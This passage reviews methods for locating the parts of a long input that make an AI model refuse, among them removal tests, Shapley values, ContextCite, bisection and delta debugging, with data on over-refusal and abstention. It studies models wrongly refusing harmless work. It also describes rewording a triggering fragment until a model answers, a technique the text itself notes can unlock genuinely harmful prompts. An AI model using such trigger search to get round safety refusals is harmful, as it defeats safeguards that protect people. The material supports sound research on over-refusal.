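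Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the added refusals. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range, which suggests it was handling the input worse overall. Its refusal rate fell again at 800,000 tokens, although its performance kept worsening. The researchers reached the models through outside services and couldn't rule out that those services' safety filters affected the results.

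Models can refuse more often as the input gets longer, even when it is unrelated to safety. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models a reference work about an invented universe and asked questions that contained a false detail, such as the wrong width for a star. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 0% of these questions at 2,000 tokens, 70% at 64,000 and 90% at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5 declined 15% at 2,000 tokens and 79% at 512,000. The other three also declined more often in long inputs, peaking between 15% and 36%.

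These were probably abstentions for lack of information rather than safety refusals. The text described fictional solar systems, guilds and creatures. When Eliav asked Sonnet 5 to recall facts from the longest version in one format, three-quarters of its incorrect responses were claims that the information was insufficient. He suggests that developers may have trained models to abstain rather than risk a confident mistake, but his experiment couldn't test this.

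A model can also abstain on a short input. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gave a model three true but irrelevant passages and told it to answer only from them. The model abstained in all 147 runs, although it answered about 84% of the questions correctly without any passages. It abstained because it was following the instruction and the passages didn't contain the answer, not because of any phrase in them.

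Abstentions can make a model look safer than it is. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, asked five open models harmful questions and found the fewest unsafe responses when the accompanying documents were harmless and irrelevant. Gemma 3 answered 26% of the questions correctly without documents but 2% with irrelevant ones. They argue that researchers should separate refusals from failures to find the answer. Before looking for a trigger, an investigator should likewise check whether the response cites a safety concern or missing information.

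### What a search for one passage would find

The table shows what we would find by testing one passage at a time for necessity and sufficiency in a system that always gives the same result for the same input.

| Pattern | Deleting one passage at a time | Presenting one passage at a time |
|---|---|---|
| One local phrase | The refusal ends for one passage | The system usually refuses that passage |
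| Several redundant phrases | The refusal never ends | The system refuses several passages |
| Meaning spread over distant passages | The refusal ends for each passage that the combination needs | The system answers every time |
| Gradual build-up | The refusal may never end | The system answers every time |
| Length alone | The refusal usually continues | The system answers every time |

When several phrases can each trigger a refusal on their own, an investigator who deletes them one at a time may wrongly conclude that the document has no trigger. An investigator who tests passages separately but stops at the first refusal will remove that passage and find that the model still refuses the document. When the refusal depends on the combined meaning of two passages, deleting either one can prevent it, so an investigator who stops after finding the first may wrongly conclude that it is the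 only cause.

When a trigger builds up gradually over a conversation, the refusal may not come from any particular turn. Suppose each of ten turns adds one point to a score, and the system refuses at seven points or more. Deleting up to three turns leaves at least seven points, so the system still refuses. Deleting any four ends the refusal, so many different sets of turns could be identified as the trigger.

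Build-up and length can give identical results in both tests. To tell them apart, an investigator can replace several passages with neutral text of the same length. If the system then answers, the content of those passages probably mattered. If it refuses no matter which passages are replaced, but answers when the input is shorter, length is the more likely cause.

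## What does removing passages show?

The most direct way to look for a trigger is to change which passages the system receives and see whether it still refuses. Different tests can give opposite results when a document has more than one trigger. Removing text can also change the refusal score for reasons unrelated to the text's content.

### Leave-one-out, keep-one-in and occlusion

Let *f*(*S*) be the refusal score when the system receives the instruction together with the passages in *S*, and let *N* again be all sixteen passages. Leave-one-out removes passage *i* and measures how far the score falls:

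LOO(*i*) = *f*(*N*) − *f*(*N* without *i*)

Keep-one-in presents passage *i* without the others and measures how far the score rises above that of the instruction by itself:

KOI(*i*) = *f*(*i* alone) − *f*(no passages)

If a refusal is given the value 1 and an answer 0, a passage has a leave-one-out score of 1 when it is necessary for the refusal and a keep-one-in score of 1 when it is sufficient.

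Sliding-window occlusion removes *w* neighbouring passages at once, beginning with passage *j*, and then moves the window along:

OCC(*j*) = *f*(*N*) − *f*(*N* without *j*, …, *j* + *w* − 1)

Leave-one-out is occlusion with a window of one passage. A wider window can detect a trigger that spans a passage boundary, or two redundant triggers close together. In the either-trigger case, passages 5 and 12 are far apart, so the window must cover at least eight passages to remove both. Of the nine windows of that size, only the one from passage 5 to passage 12 ends the refusal. The manager would learn that the cause is in those eight passages, but not that it consists of two separate passages.

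### How removal distorts the input

Each test compares the original document with an altered one, and the system may react to damage caused by the removal, such as a change in what a pronoun refers to. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three sentences: John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and he sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John. The same could happen in the laboratory report. Suppose passage 6 is about patient records, passage 7 is about expired test kits, and passage 8 begins "We destroyed them in March". Without passage 7, the laboratory seems to have destroyed its patient records.

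Deleting a passage also shortens the input and moves the later text forward. If the deleted passage gave an innocent explanation for a suspicious one, the refusal score can rise, which makes the leave-one-out score negative.

Masking leaves a gap where the passage was. The simplest mask is a placeholder such as "[removed]", but a model may treat this as a redaction, and a classifier's training data may have included few such documents. People with access to the weights can instead hide the passage from the model's attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) shows that hiding a token in every layer gives the same result as deleting it and keeping the other tokens' original position numbers. This avoids the shift in position, but "them" in passage 8 would still refer to the wrong thing.

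Replacing the passage with neutral text preserves the length of the input and the position of everything else, but the new text has its own content. A paragraph about the weather would be strange in a laboratory report, while a careful rewrite of the passage might keep the feature that caused the refusal. Trying several replacements shows how much the result depends on the text chosen.

In *XPrompt*, Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024) masked three random tokens in prompts to a chat version of Llama 2 and measured how likely the model still was to produce its original response. The probability fell to 84% of its earlier value on average for a set of general instructions, but only to 96% for longer questions about mental health. Removing a little text therefore probably does less harm in a long document. Keep-one-in is at the other extreme, since it removes fifteen of the sixteen passages.

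Deleting the harmless passages serves as a control. If deleting passage 5 ends the refusal and deleting any other passage doesn't, general damage to the input is an unlikely explanation. It is even less likely if replacing passage 5 with neutral text also ends the refusal.

### Results in the three cases

In the either-trigger case, passages 5 and 12 are each sufficient to cause a refusal, but neither is necessary. Leave-one-out therefore gives both a score of 0, the same as the passage on opening hours, while keep-one-in gives both a score of 1.

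In the both-triggers case, each trigger is necessary but not sufficient for refusal, so the scores are reversed. The last two columns of the table show methods that combine many removals.

| Case | Passage | Leave-one-out | Keep-one-in | Shapley value | Linear weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-trigger | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Single-trigger | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either-trigger | 5 and 12, each | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
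| Both-triggers | 5 and 12, each | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

The same failures occur when people trace ordinary answers to their sources. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that reads "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie" and concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie. Keep-one-in misses both sentences because neither supports the conclusion alone. In another example from the paper, two passages each contain the release date of a television series. Leave-one-out misses both because the model can take the date from whichever remains.

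Running both tests on the laboratory report takes 32 trials and costs about 51 cents at Fable 5.2's input price, almost all of it for leave-one-out. Together they distinguish the three cases, but both tests miss some triggers. In the ten-turn conversation, for example, each turn adds one point and the system refuses at seven. Removing one turn leaves nine points, and presenting one turn alone gives one point, so every turn scores zero on both tests.

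### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed a way in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among players who earn them jointly. Applied to the laboratory report, the method puts the sixteen passages in a random order and adds them to the instruction one at a time. Each passage receives credit for the change in the refusal score when it arrives. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

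φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every selection *S* that doesn't contain passage *i*, |*S*| is the number of passages in *S*, and *n* is the total number of passages. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the passages in *S* come before *i*.

Passage 5 has a Shapley value of ½ in both the either-trigger and both-triggers cases. In the either-trigger case, the refusal begins when the first trigger is added, and passage 5 is added before passage 12 in half of all orders. In the both-triggers case, the refusal begins when the second trigger is added, and passage 5 is added after passage 12 in the other half.

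The formula shows why the two cases give the same value. The other fourteen passages have no effect, so for passage 5 the sum reduces to two terms:

φ(5) = ½ [ *f*(5 alone) − *f*(no passages) ] + ½ [ *f*(5 and 12) − *f*(12 alone) ]

The first bracket is the keep-one-in score, and the second equals the leave-one-out score. In the either-trigger case they are 1 and 0, and in the both-triggers case they are 0 and 1. The average is ½ in both cases, so the manager can't tell from it whether to change one passage or two.

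Shapley values always add up to the score of the whole document minus the score of the instruction alone, which is 1 in all three cases. Leave-one-out scores can add up to less, so a refusal can seem to have no cause. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example with three AI agents that produce the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Each agent's leave-one-out score is zero because the other two still supply the answer, while each agent's Shapley value is 14/3.

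Shapley values also detect gradual build-up, which both simple tests miss. In the ten-turn conversation, the model refuses once any seven turns are present. Each turn is the seventh one added in one-tenth of all possible orders, so each has a value of 1/10. These values correctly show that all ten turns contributed equally, but they don't show that removing any four would end the refusal.

### The cost of Shapley values

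An exact calculation for the laboratory report would require all 65,536 selections. The average selection has eight passages and costs about 1.6 cents, for a total of roughly $1,050. Each additional passage doubles the number of selections.

Investigators therefore usually estimate the values from a sample of random orders. Each order takes fifteen new trials, because the empty selection and the full document are the same in every order. With 100 orders, a value of ½ has a standard error of 0.05, and the 1,500 trials cost about $24. Wang and colleagues note that these estimates are poor with few orders and very expensive with many, especially for long inputs.

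They also found that most of the individual credits contain little information, because a passage may matter only when certain other passages are already present. They therefore average only the largest credits, for example the top 20%. On the laboratory report, this would raise the scores of passages 5 and 12 from ½ to 1, making them easier to separate from noise. The scores would rise in both two-trigger cases, so they would still not distinguish the two cases.

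Kernel SHAP, one of the SHAP family of methods for estimating Shapley values, fits a weighted regression to the results of random removals. Trials that keep almost all or almost none of the passages get far more weight than the rest. With sixteen passages, a trial that keeps one passage gets about 3,400 times the weight of a trial that keeps eight.

*MaxShapley* (2025) reduces the computation needed to calculate Shapley values for search engines that write answers from several web pages. A language model divides the answer into key points and judges how well each page supports each point. Simple arithmetic then gives the Shapley values. Kernel SHAP used seven to nine times as many tokens to rank the sources equally well on two sets of questions, and four times as many on a third. The method needs an answer whose content a source could support, so it is hard to apply to a refusal that says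 only "I can't help with that".

Leave-one-out may be good enough when compute is limited. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compared it with Shapley values for deciding which passages to keep in a model's input, and found it less accurate and less robust, but a reasonable choice under that limit.

### Linear models and random removals

Another approach is to remove passages at random many times and fit a simple model to the results. Let *xᵢ* be 1 if passage *i* is present and 0 if it is absent. A linear model approximates the refusal score as

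*f*(*S*) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*x*₁₆

where *b* is a constant and each weight *wᵢ* serves as the score of a passage. If every passage is in or out according to its own coin flip, the presence of one passage is unrelated to the presence of any other. The best-fitting weight for passage 5 is then the average score of the selections with passage 5 minus the average score of those without it.

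When either passage alone is enough to trigger a refusal, the system refuses every selection that contains passage 5 and half of those that don't, namely the ones that contain passage 12. Passage 5's weight is therefore 1 − ½ = ½. When a refusal requires both passages, the system refuses half of the selections that contain passage 5 and none of the others, so the weight is ½ − 0 = ½. The same calculation gives passage 12 a weight of ½ in both cases.

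The weights are therefore identical in the two cases, but the constant *b* is ¼ in the either-trigger case and −¼ in the both-triggers case. An easier way to tell the cases apart is to look at a trial that included passage 5 but not passage 12. A refusal in that trial means passage 5 is enough without passage 12, and an answer means it isn't.

Errors in the linear model's predictions also show that some passages interact. The model predicts every outcome exactly in the single-trigger case, but each prediction is off by ¼ in the other two cases, because no sum of separate effects can represent "either" or "both". An investigator who sees such errors can test passages together.

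### ContextCite

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies this idea to the responses of language models. They wanted to find the sentences that caused a statement, which may differ from the sentences that support it. The method has five steps:

1. Divide the input into units, usually sentences.
2. Keep or remove each unit at random with equal probability, and repeat this to produce, for example, 32 altered inputs.
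3. For each altered input, compute the probability that the model would write its original response. The model doesn't need to generate a new one.
4. Convert each probability into log-odds, which can take any value, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1.
5. Fit a linear model with LASSO and use its weights as the scores.

LASSO chooses the weights that minimize the prediction error plus a penalty on their total size:

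(1/2*m*) Σ (actual log-odds − predicted log-odds)² + λ Σ |*wᵢ*|

Here *m* is the number of altered inputs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A passage gets a nonzero weight only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty, so most weights become exactly zero. The penalty also shrinks the remaining weights slightly. Applying LASSO to the 0/1 verdicts on all 65,536 selections, with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' setting of λ = 0.01, would reduce the weights of ½ to 0.46.

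For refusals, it is better to replace the probability of the original response with a broader refusal score, so that changes in wording don't count. The score should also begin at the start of the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that if a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence follows from the first, so the method may find no source for it in the input. Likewise, after a response begins with "I can't help with this", the explanation that follows may depend little on the trigger.

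### Why a few runs can be enough

A linear model of 98 sentences has 98 weights, and ordinary regression can't determine them from 32 measurements. ContextCite often can, because usually only a few sentences matter, a property called sparsity.

Suppose passage 5 is the only trigger in the laboratory report, so the system refuses exactly when that passage is included. An investigator tests ten random selections of passages. The probability that another given passage is included in exactly the same selections as passage 5 is 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The chance that any of the other fifteen matches is at most 15/1,024, or about 1.5%, so ten trials nearly always identify the trigger, compared with sixteen for leave-one-out. With 98 passages, about six times as many, three more trials bring the chance of a match down to about 1.2%.

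More generally, the number of runs grows as *k* log *d*, where *d* is the number of passages and *k* is the number that matter. Real systems need more runs than the laboratory example because their scores are noisy and minor passages have small effects. The advantage disappears if many passages matter, as in a gradual build-up.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small, older models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using two sets of questions and one set of news articles to summarize. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how much less likely the original statement became. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and methods based on attention, gradients and similarity of meaning. Leave-one-out needed about five times as many runs on one set of questions, where the average article had 166 sentences. ContextCite also found more influential sentences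 than Kernel SHAP, especially with few runs.

The linear model's predictions were less accurate when the units were single words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement may depend on many individual words, and that words affect one another more strongly than sentences do. They also expect the linear model to fail when many passages contain the same information. They recommend checking the linear model by setting aside a few random removals and testing whether it predicts their results.

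### How log-odds change the picture

Log-odds can reveal redundant triggers that a 0/1 verdict hides. Suppose a model's log-odds of refusing start at −3, and passages 5 and 12 each add 6. The probability of refusal is about 5% with neither passage, 95% with one, and 99.99% with both. As in the either-trigger case, one passage is usually enough to cause a refusal. Removing passage 5 and keeping passage 12 lowers the probability by only 5 points but lowers the log-odds by 6, so leave-one-out detects passage 5's effect when it uses log-odds.

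The both-triggers case has starting log-odds of −9. The probability of refusal is then about 0.01% with neither passage, 5% with one and 95% with both. Removing passage 5 still lowers the log-odds by 6. The linear model fits both cases perfectly with the same two weights of 6, and only the constant differs.

The manager can't use this, because the API returns only a verdict. Estimating the log-odds from repeated trials would mean telling 99.99% apart from, say, 99.9%, which takes thousands of trials. A 0/1 verdict has no finite log-odds, so anyone who applies ContextCite to single verdicts has to skip the conversion or limit the values.

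### AttriBoT's shortcuts

Leave-one-out needs one run for every passage, which is slow with large models. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several ways to approximate leave-one-out scores with less computation.

The first is caching. A language model processes text in order, so removing passage 12 doesn't affect its calculations for passages 1 to 11, and the program can store and reuse them. For the laboratory report, leave-one-out normally processes sixteen versions of fifteen passages each, or 240 passages. With caching, it processes only the text after each gap, or 15 + 14 + … + 0 = 120 passages. Liu and colleagues measured a speedup of about 1.6 times in practice, with almost no loss of accuracy.

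Another shortcut is grouping. The program scores whole paragraphs by removing them, then tests only the sentences inside the highest-scoring ones. This works if the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of removing its sentences. For Llama 3.1 70B on a set of questions, the correlation between the two was 0.97.

A smaller model from the same family can also stand in for the large one by computing how likely the large model's response would be with each sentence removed. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88. Alternatively, the small model can select a shortlist of passages for the large model to test. When the 8-billion-parameter model kept the top ten, the shortlist included 85% of the passages that most affected the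 large model's response.

Together, these shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster. All the tests used questions that the model could answer from the supplied text.

Grouping can fail on a refusal with two triggers. Suppose the investigator divides the laboratory report into four groups of four passages, which puts passages 5 and 12 in different groups. In the single-trigger case, four trials find the right group and four more find the passage, for a total of eight, half as many as leave-one-out needs. In the either-trigger case, removing any one group leaves a trigger in place, so every group scores zero and the scores don't show which groups to keep. In the both-triggers case, two groups score 1. If the program keeps only one of them, the shortened report no longer causes a refusal.

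Using a substitute model is also riskier for explaining refusals than for explaining factual answers. Developers can train two models to refuse different things, whereas the date of an event is in the same sentence whichever model reads it.

### JoPA's search for joint effects

The remaining option is to look for a set of tokens that matter together. *JoPA* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the published version of *XPrompt*, gives the example request "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". If either "doctor" or "patient" is missing, the model can infer it from the other, so leave-one-out gives both words low scores. It ranks "his" highest.

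JoPA fixes the number of tokens to mask, *k*, and searches for the set whose removal makes the original response least likely. It first computes a gradient to estimate how sensitive the response is to each token, and masks the *k* tokens with the largest gradients. It then repeatedly tries swapping a masked token for an unmasked one, favouring tokens with large gradients, and keeps a swap only if it makes the original response less likely.

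On Llama 2, the difference between JoPA and leave-one-out was greatest for news articles. Masking the three tokens JoPA selected reduced the probability of the original response to 60% of its earlier value, compared with 91% for the three tokens leave-one-out ranked highest. JoPA's search took about 15 seconds per prompt, while the implementation of leave-one-out that Chang and colleagues used took 20 to 30 minutes.

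Searching for sets of passages to remove can separate the two cases that Shapley values do not distinguish. In the either-trigger case, no single removal ends the refusal, and only one of the 120 possible pairs does. In the both-triggers case, removing passage 5 or passage 12 is enough, so the 29 pairs that include at least one of them also end the refusal. The investigator should start with *k* = 1 and increase it only if necessary, because a search with *k* = 2 in the both-triggers case could return passage 5 together with an irrelevant passage.

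JoPA's swaps need a finely graded score. Suppose the search on the either-trigger case starts with two irrelevant passages masked and uses only 0/1 verdicts. A single swap can mask only one of passages 5 and 12, so the system still refuses, and the search rejects the swap and never reaches the right pair. Testing all 120 pairs works with verdicts alone and costs about $3.40, but sets of three require 560 trials.

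### Sketching all leave-one-out values

Liaw and colleagues reported in November 2026 that approximating every leave-one-out value at once doesn't have to take more model evaluations as the input gets longer, provided that the score changes smoothly as text fades out.

The method gives each token a number between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves it in place and 1 hides it completely from the model's attention. Let φ(***w***) be the score when the tokens have the numbers ***w***. This φ is unrelated to the Shapley value. The leave-one-out test for token *i* sets its number to 1 and all others to 0.

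Rather than run every test, the algorithm examines how the score changes near the intact prompt. A Taylor expansion describes this change as a sum of terms. First-order terms describe the effect of each token if the score changed in a straight line, and a single backward pass through the model gives all of them. Higher-order terms correct for curvature and for combinations of tokens, but there are too many to compute individually. The algorithm estimates the necessary ones as follows:

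1. It picks a random direction, which changes all of the token settings at once by different amounts.
2. It computes how the first-order effects themselves change along that direction. This gives a rough estimate of the higher-order terms for every token, called a sketch.
3. It repeats this for several directions and averages the results after discarding the most extreme ones.
4. It runs the exact leave-one-out test for the tokens with the least certain estimates.

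For an error proportional to ε, the number of evaluations is proportional to √(log(1/ε))/ε, or to the number of tokens if that is smaller. In the first case, halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of evaluations. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no algorithm restricted to the same kinds of evaluation can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee depends on a condition called stability. Let ‖*T*⁽ʳ⁾‖ be the overall size of the terms of order *r*, which is the square root of the sum of their squared coefficients. The score is stable if

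‖*T*⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(*B*)/*B*ʳ for every *B* > 0 and every *r* ≥ 1

where α(*B*) is a bound that doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. With *B* = 4, for example, the limit on the terms becomes four times smaller with each higher order. Complicated interactions can exist, but their total size has to shrink quickly.

In a small experiment, Llama-3.2-1B answered a question about twelve paragraphs, one of which contained the answer. Liaw and colleagues tested that paragraph exactly and estimated the other eleven. The terms shrank over the first four orders, as stability requires, and the new sketches varied less than those of an earlier method. They note that with only twelve paragraphs, running every test directly may be faster. The method would be more useful for finding individual tokens in a very long input.

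It also requires access to the model's weights and a score that changes smoothly, so it can't use a verdict that is only ever 0 or 1. Even perfect estimates would have the limitations of leave-one-out. If two triggers are redundant and the score is a probability close to 1, both true leave-one-out values are close to zero.

### Tests on refusals

Most of this evidence comes from question answering and other ordinary tasks. AttriBoT's tests all used questions, the sketching experiment used one question, and JoPA's tests used general instructions, news articles and questions about mental health. Other papers have applied removal methods to safety decisions. *Beyond Over-Refusal* used SHAP and token ablation to look for the words that cause refusals, and *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) used SHAP on a classifier of unsafe prompts. Both worked with individual words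 or tokens, and how their methods work doesn't establish how accurate they are.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran a small test of ContextCite on long documents that caused refusals. They inserted text into Wikipedia articles to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarize them, and collected 22 examples. ContextCite ranked the inserted text first in 85% of them. Planted text like this is probably easier to find than a natural trigger, because it has a strong effect and is the only such passage in the article.

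The experiment counted one result as a miss even though ContextCite had apparently found the real cause of a mistaken refusal. In an article about Tupper Lake, a town in New York, the method gave the highest score to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who had set himself on fire outside the United Nations. Phi-3-mini refused the original article even without the inserted text.

Tang, Pitis and McIlraith (2026), in *Optimizing a Margin of Safety via Prompt Repair for Large Language Models*, combined leave-one-out with add-one-in, their name for adding a single span to a minimal prompt. They wanted to make prompts safer, so they looked for spans that weakened appropriate refusals. Their score is a margin between two prepared responses:

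*M* = average log-probability per token of the safe response − average log-probability per token of the unsafe response

In their main example, a user asks for the last four digits of a client's social security number. The safe response refuses, and the unsafe one gives a number. Leave-one-out showed that a sentence conveying urgency weakened the refusal most, while a sentence about protecting personal information strengthened it most. Removing the urgent sentence and strengthening the protective instructions raised the margin by 14.4. The margin also rose in all five kinds of situation they tested, including on reworded requests.

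The two tests sometimes disagreed. A span about conflicting instructions made the refusal slightly more likely in the full prompt but less likely when it was the only addition. Tang and colleagues treat such disagreements as signs that spans interact. To find out why a model refuses the laboratory report, an investigator could use the same margin to compare a typical refusal with the beginning of a summary, and look for passages that favour the refusal. The study used only Llama-3.2-1B, with thresholds chosen by inspection, and the results depend on which two responses the researchers compare.

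## Can repeated halving find the trigger?

Leave-one-out needs a test for every passage, though most usually have nothing to do with the refusal. Repeated halving discards large parts of the document at once and checks whether the system still refuses the rest. It works well when one passage causes the refusal. Simple halving fails when two distant passages cause the refusal together, but delta debugging, an algorithm from software testing, can still find them.

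### Plain bisection

Bisection tests the first half of a document. If the system refuses, the search continues in that half. If the system answers, the search moves to the second half without testing it, because the trigger should be there. In the single-trigger case, the search goes as follows:

1. The system refuses passages 1–8.
2. It answers when given passages 1–4, so the trigger should be in passages 5–8.
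3. It refuses passages 5–6.
4. It refuses passage 5.

These four tests cost about 3 cents at Fable 5.2's input price, compared with 48 cents for leave-one-out. The savings grow with length, because doubling the document adds only one test. An input of 4,000 passages, which would fill Fable 5.2's context window, takes 12 tests. Each test is half as long as the one before, so all 12 cost about $8. Leave-one-out would take 4,000 tests at almost $8 each, or roughly $32,000.

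Bisection works only if the document has one trigger, the system always gives the same verdict on the same text, and the surrounding text makes no difference. If passages 5 and 12 can each trigger a refusal on their own, the search finds passage 5 in the same four tests and never tests passages 9–16. When the manager deletes passage 5, the system still refuses because of passage 12.

In the both-triggers case, the system answers when given passages 1–8 and also when given passages 9–16. An investigator who tests both halves has to stop there, knowing only that neither half is enough to cause a refusal. An investigator who tests only the first half assumes the trigger is in passages 9–16 and keeps halving. The system answers when given passages 9–12, then 13–14, then 15, so the investigator concludes that the trigger is passage 16, which has no effect on the refusal. Testing passage 16 alone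 would expose the mistake.

Removing the surrounding text can also mislead the search, which may settle on a passage that looks suspicious only in a short extract.

### Delta debugging

Software engineers face a similar problem when a large file crashes a program and they need to know which part is responsible. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) describes an algorithm for this called ddmin, short for minimizing delta debugging. In one example, an 896-line web page crashed the Mozilla browser when printed. ddmin reduced the page to one line in 57 tests, and a second run reduced that line to a single tag, `<SELECT>`.

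When neither half of the input causes the crash, ddmin divides the input into smaller blocks and tries removing them one at a time. Removing a small block leaves most of the input in place, so the rest is more likely to still cause the crash, but each successful test removes less.

The algorithm stops when the remaining input is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single unit would prevent the crash. A 1-minimal input isn't always the smallest input that causes the crash, because the file may contain a shorter one elsewhere, or removing two units at once might leave an input that still causes it. Finding the smallest input with certainty can require testing every selection of units, which means all 65,536 for the laboratory report.

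For an input of *n* units, ddmin needs at most 2 log₂ *n* tests if one unit causes the crash regardless of what surrounds it. In the worst case, it needs *n*² + 3*n* tests. For sixteen passages, these limits are 8 and 304.

The standard algorithm makes blocks with equal numbers of units, even if some units are much longer than others. *WDD* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) divides the input by length instead, because a longer block is more likely to contain the cause. On 62 test inputs, this cut the running time of one ddmin-based tool by 51% and of another by 7%. The same change could help with documents that mix one-line headings and long paragraphs.

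### The version for refusals

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DDOR*, applied ddmin to refusals. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Set the number of blocks, *n*, to two.
2. Divide the remaining text into *n* blocks of neighbouring units.
3. Remove the first block and test the rest. If the model still refuses, discard the block for good, lower *n* by one (but never below two) and return to step 2.
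4. If the model answers, put the block back and try removing the next one.
5. If the model answers after every removal, double *n*, up to the number of units left, and return to step 2. If every block is already a single unit, stop.

The search also stops when only one unit remains. Lowering *n* by one after a successful removal keeps the blocks about the same size.

In the single-trigger case, DDOR takes seven tests. Removing passages 1–8 ends the refusal, so DDOR puts them back and removes passages 9–16. It then removes passages 1–4, and the refusal continues. Removing passages 5–6 ends the refusal, so it puts them back and removes passages 7–8. Removing passage 5 also ends the refusal, so it puts that passage back and removes passage 6, which leaves only passage 5.

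In the either-trigger case, the algorithm takes five tests and finds only passage 12. The first test removes passages 1–8, and the system still refuses because passage 12 remains, so the algorithm discards passage 5 for good. If it tried removing the last block first, it would find passage 5 and discard passage 12.

In the both-triggers case, it takes 20 tests and finds both passages:

| Passages left | Blocks | Result | Tests |
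|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 2 | Removes nothing | 2 |
| 1–16 | 4 | Removes 1–4 | 1 |
| 5–16 | 3 | Removes 13–16 | 3 |
| 5–12 | 2 | Removes nothing | 2 |
| 5–12 | 4 | Removes 7–8 | 2 |
| 5, 6, 9–12 | 3 | Removes 9–10 | 2 |
| 5, 6, 11, 12 | 2 | Removes nothing | 2 |
| 5, 6, 11, 12 | 4 | Removes 6 | 2 |
| 5, 11, 12 | 3 | Removes 11 | 2 |
| 5, 12 | 2 | Removes nothing and stops | 2 |

Three of the 20 tests repeat earlier ones, so a program that stores its results needs to run only 17. The three searches cost about 5, 4 and 19 cents. In the both-triggers case, leave-one-out finds both passages with fewer tests (16), but it costs more because almost every test includes nearly the whole report.

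The original ddmin also tests each block alone, which DDOR omits. Adding these tests would raise the number of different tests in the both-triggers case from 17 to 23 without changing the result. They could help if harmless text weakens the system's reaction to a trigger, since a small block might then cause a refusal when a larger one doesn't.

### DDOR's experiments

Zhou and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. They first removed whole sentences and switched to single words only when one sentence was left, because deleting words at random often makes text ungrammatical. The search reduces their example prompt, "How do I kill a python process running in the background?", to the word "kill". If a refusal depends on two sentences together, the procedure they describe would return both sentences in full.

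They used Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small guard model that can label refusals as well as unsafe text, to decide whether each response was a refusal. Three experts checked 400 of its labels, half of them refusals. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its refusal labels that were correct with the share of real refusals it found, was 0.985. All six errors were responses it wrongly labelled as refusals.

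DDOR searched prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench, two collections of requests that sound dangerous but are meant to be harmless. It made an average of 10.57 calls to the model per prompt for XSTest and 17.66 for OR-Bench. The prompts average 8 words in XSTest and 18 in OR-Bench. Leave-one-out, which removes each word in turn, would need about one call per word, so DDOR saved few calls or none. These figures are little help in predicting how many calls a document would need, because halving has far more text to discard there.

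The researchers grouped 994 fragments from GPT-5's refusals into 15 clusters by meaning. Clusters about illicit activity contained 28% of the fragments, and those about cybersecurity 24%. The rest concerned manipulation of information, weapons and violence, chemicals, and fraud. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the search had found real triggers because every fragment was related to safety. This is weak evidence because the prompts were written to sound dangerous and many of their other words would fit the same clusters.

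They also had GPT-4o write new harmless prompts that each contained two of the fragments. The six models refused an average of 57% of these, compared with 49% of the OR-Bench prompts that the fragments came from.

### Repairing prompts

DDOR repairs a mistakenly refused prompt by using GPT-4o to reword only the fragment that DDOR found. In the Python example, "kill" becomes "terminate". Zhou and colleagues compared this with rewording the whole prompt. They measured how well each method preserved the meaning by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The maximum similarity is 1. The table gives averages for the six models.

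| Prompts | Text reworded | Refusals repaired | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Fragment only | 86% | 0.80 |
| XSTest | Whole prompt | 83% | 0.79 |
| OR-Bench | Fragment only | 52% | 0.89 |
| OR-Bench | Whole prompt | 64% | 0.83 |

The XSTest results probably come from only a few dozen prompts per model. For example, the repair rate for gpt-oss-20b was 72.41%, which matches 21 successes out of 29.

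On OR-Bench, rewording the fragment left almost half of the refusals in place. Zhou and colleagues suggest that some prompts contained other triggers, as in the either-trigger case. The new wording may also have kept the meaning that caused the refusal.

Some of the OR-Bench refusals may also have been correct. In a separate check, experts labelled 150 supposedly harmless prompts from the same OR-Bench set and 150 from its toxic set. The error rates that Zhou and colleagues report imply that the experts judged 198 of the 300 prompts harmful. Only 150 came from the toxic set, so at least 48 of the supposedly harmless prompts were judged harmful. Getting a model to answer one of these would be a safety failure, but it would count as a success in the repair rate.

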